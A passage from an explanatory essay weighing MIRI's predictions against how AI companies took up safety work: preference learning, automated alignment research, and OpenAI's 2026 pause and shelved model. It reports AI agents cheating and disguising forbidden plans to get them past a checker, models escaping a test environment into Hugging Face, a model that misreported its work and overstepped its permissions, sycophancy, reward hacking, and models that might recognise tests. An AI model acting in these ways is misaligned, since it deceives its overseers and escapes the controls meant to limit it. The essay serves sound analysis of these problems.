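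Researchers have also applied some of the older mathematics to language models. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, the 2025 paper that works through the FairBot equilibrium, language models write strategies as code for other players to read. The method is meant to help programs adapt to one another in shared tasks, not to keep a powerful AI under control.

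## Whether AI developers took up the problem on their own

MIRI's claim that nobody else would do the work could have been right even if its mathematics was wrong. In 2013 Yudkowsky expected that people making AI more capable would not work on the problem of its goals, and that this would still be true 30 years later. Thirteen years later, the large AI companies have safety researchers and written safety policies, and they have decided against releasing at least one model.

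Yudkowsky was wrong if he meant that developers would do no serious safety work, but the record supports him much better if he meant that they would leave out what MIRI considered the hard part, which was giving a machine the right goals and keeping them right as it grew more capable.

### Safety becomes a machine learning subject

Two of MIRI's critics from the October 2013 meeting helped to turn AI safety into ordinary machine learning research. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems about accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed machine learning systems. Steinhardt and Christiano were among the colleagues. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain and a fourth at OpenAI. Their running example was a robot that cleans an office:

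| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone because it can't keep asking people what is theirs |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning materials in an office |

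Some of these problems are Yudkowsky's worries applied to household robots. A robot that blinds itself to avoid seeing mess has the same fault as his AI that pursues smiles instead of happiness. The last problem is a mild form of what he called a change of context.

The obvious fixes also fail in ways he would have recognised. If the designers penalise the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, it will also try to stop other people from changing anything. If they instead penalise its influence, measured by how many different outcomes it can choose between, the penalty for being able to press a button that cuts the power to a million homes is tiny, because the button gives it only two outcomes. The robot might also smash a vase now to lose the ability to break it later.

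Amodei and his colleagues differed from MIRI mainly in wanting problems ready for experiments. They thought accidents could be discussed without bringing in superintelligence, and they described MIRI's work as "at a more philosophical level". Researchers took up their list of problems, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls "commonly cited" before examining what it misses in real cases.

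### Learning goals from comparisons

A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a practical way to give a program a goal that nobody had written down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes at once:

1. The program acts, and learns to get as much *predicted* reward as it can.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
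3. A second neural network, which supplies the predicted rewards, adjusts them to fit the person's choices.

If the second network gives the two clips total rewards of $R_1$ and $R_2$, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

A lead of 2 points means an 88 percent chance. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. People judged less than 1 percent of what the program did, yet a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of a person's time.

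With a language model, people compare two written answers instead of two clips. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites follow-ups including a 2020 paper on summarising text, which Amodei and Christiano co-wrote, and another on getting language models to follow instructions. The method became standard in commercial chatbots. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat.

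Steinhardt had foreseen much of this. Christiano and colleagues start from the difficulty he had pointed to in 2013, that complicated goals are hard to specify by hand. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Steinhardt also says that the task's complexity matters less than how indirect the supervision is. Comparing clips is more indirect than his example of an expert driver, since the person only has to recognise a good backflip, not perform one.

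He also underestimated how much work the field had already done. He couldn't name anyone working on the problem, but the 2017 paper lists half a dozen papers from 2011 to 2013 on learning from human ratings or rankings. The programs in those papers handled only simple tasks, and some relied on features that people had chosen by hand. The 2017 program learned to play Atari games without such features.

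Today's language models routinely form concepts like slipperiness and can explain why someone playing *Super Mario Bros.* dodges the turtles. Market incentives led developers to make more progress in this area than Yudkowsky expected.

His objection to using human approval as a goal has lasted better. He said that the category of things people agree with would include "all the ways you fool humans". Steinhardt answered that a good model of people would distinguish agreement after careful thought from agreement after an emotional appeal. Perhaps it would, but the training rewards agreement of either kind. Suppose raters can't check the facts and prefer a flattering false answer to a correct one 60 percent of the time. The best-fitting rewards then put the false answer ahead by

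$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.4,$$

and hiring more raters of the same kind only makes that number more precise. Researchers call a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear "sycophancy", and in 2026 they were still trying to train it away.

At the 2013 meeting, Steinhardt suggested that Yudkowsky wanted a concrete proposal for how people could supervise an AI to update its values. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he would then point out "how it will kill you instead". Learning from preferences is such a proposal. So far it has produced useful products with a known fault, which is a better result than he predicted but well short of an AI whose goals match people's.

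### AI systems as alignment researchers

Karnofsky had wanted to wait until people could experiment on an AI in a laboratory. By 2026 they could, and AI systems were carrying out some of the experiments. In August of that year, Chen and colleagues reported an experiment from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei now runs. They had agents built on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model try to fix ten faults in smaller models, including sycophancy and deception.

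Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip and shared the results. The experimenters scored a method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed:

$$\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}.$$

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap for deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. For example, a model that was honest in 40 percent of tests before training would have to be honest in 91 percent afterwards to close that much of the gap. The comparison favors the agents, because the 28 human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly luck. But the agents' best methods also worked on larger models and on tests the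 agents had never seen.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their AI agents beat human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher $150. This is good evidence for Karnofsky's prediction that better AI would make the problem easier to study. It also counts against the strongest reading of Yudkowsky's forecast, because some of this research is about the hard part of the problem. People will be in the weaker model's position if they ever have to supervise machines smarter than they are.

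However, Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, so the agents were not quite the honest tool Karnofsky had imagined. In most cases the agents just re-ran the same method to get a better score by luck, but in a few they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that checked their proposals. None of these methods were among the reported results. The cheating on safety research lends a little support to Yudkowsky's doubt that anyone could make an AI both safe and helpful enough for this research.

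The agents also need a score they can try to raise, so the experiment covers only faults that somebody already knows how to measure. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a theory of an AI's goals is correct. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), also available on the website of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argues that automated research on questions like that one will contain systematic mistakes that nobody notices. If an agent learns to satisfy reviewers, the errors that remain will be the ones they are worst at spotting. AI systems with shared training may also make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each have a 20 percent chance of missing a flaw, all three will miss it less than 1 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 20 percent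 of the time if they share a blind spot. In the August experiment, Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code and graded the open-ended audits, although benchmarks with fixed answers provided a partly separate check.

One part of the experiment comes very close to the question behind MIRI's tiling agents. Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and brought it to 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that frontier models already contribute to the development of their successors. Yudkowsky had expected AI to help build AI, while Steinhardt had doubted that systems below human level would contribute much. The researchers checked the retrained model's behaviour and found it mostly good, but nobody proved that it would keep the right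 goals.

### Safety cases and a shelved model

In July, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named this incident as one of two signs of growing risk. The company had paused some training for two weeks. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, chief executive Sam Altman explained the pause by saying that OpenAI had promised to step in when capabilities outran its ability to ensure safety.

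In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Yudkowsky's block-stacking agent had a similar conflict between its goal and its off switch, but the press reports don't establish that such a conflict is why Astra overstepped.

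A company gave up a product launch over alignment tests, which would be unlikely if Yudkowsky's view of the industry were right. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls it a rare case. The year's events also look more like the series of growing problems that Christiano expected, with people getting practice on each one, than like a single failure without warning. Yudkowsky had said that a series of gradually larger disasters would make him much more optimistic.

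However, OpenAI held Astra back for faults its tests could detect. A model that behaved well only because it recognised the tests might have passed them, and nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether that has already happened.

Closing this gap would take some account of why a model behaves as it does, and OpenAI has been fairly open about lacking a complete one. On the day of the Astra news, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those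 in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

Yudkowsky made much the same complaint about testing a weak system to learn about a strong one. An aircraft engineer can use a theory of flight to argue that a new wing will hold, but an AI developer has to argue mostly from the model's past behavior and the barriers around it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, and so depends heavily on isolating its models. It trains frontier models without live internet access and tests the barriers by having its strongest models try to break out.

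AI developers are using barriers to manage a danger they have not solved. Engineers often manage things they only partly understand, and developers may succeed for as long as the barriers are stronger than the models behind them. MIRI's argument was always about what happens when the models become stronger. It is also not yet known whether Muehlhauser was right that influential people would take the problem seriously, but too late.

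The companies also no longer act entirely on their own. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework that ties its safety practices to new requirements in California and the European Union, though it says some of its practices go further than the law. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covered three companies, found that their policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards fell short. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) records that Anthropic had promised an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. These were real commitments, but the companies set them themselves and can change them.

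### The world without MIRI

Many of the people who brought safety work into the companies had earlier dealings with MIRI, including Christiano, Amodei, Steinhardt and Jan Leike. Leike co-authored the 2017 paper on preferences and the 2026 paper on weak supervision. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* thanks Karnofsky, Beckstead and Dewey for discussions, along with Herreshoff and Taylor, who had both done research with MIRI. Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which also funded MIRI.

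This doesn't rescue Yudkowsky's forecast as he stated it. He was talking about the actual world, with MIRI in it, and he did not add "unless we persuade them". But it matters a great deal for whether MIRI was worth funding. If $T$ means that developers took up safety and $M$ that MIRI existed, MIRI's effect is

$$P(T\mid M)-P(T\mid \text{not }M).$$

History contains one case with MIRI and none without it, so the second term is guesswork.

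There are some signs that developers would have acted without MIRI. The early papers on human preferences belong to an academic line of work in machine learning. Other researchers had formally verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and before 1996 somebody had proposed formalising Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people. Amodei and colleagues suggested that problems like side effects had received little study because they become likely only with more complex agents and environments, which would have arrived whatever MIRI did. A company whose models have just broken into somebody else's computers also has reason to improve its safeguards, even if nobody there has read Yudkowsky.

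MIRI's defenders can reply that the earlier work was small and scattered, and that people already worried about advanced AI scaled it up. They began years before the accidents of 2026, and the commercial reasons for caution were much weaker then. The 2017 paper presents its method partly as a step towards addressing misalignment, and cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the concern.

If MIRI deserves credit for this, it is probably more for warning about the problem than for its theorems. Christiano came to the November 2012 workshop before MIRI had settled its new strategy, and Amodei and Steinhardt became involved while disagreeing with that strategy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* names informal essays by Christiano and one of his co-authors as an inspiration. MIRI might have reached the same people if it had carried on with conferences and essays, though a mathematician like Christiano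 may have found it easier to take the institute seriously because it had a theorem to work on.
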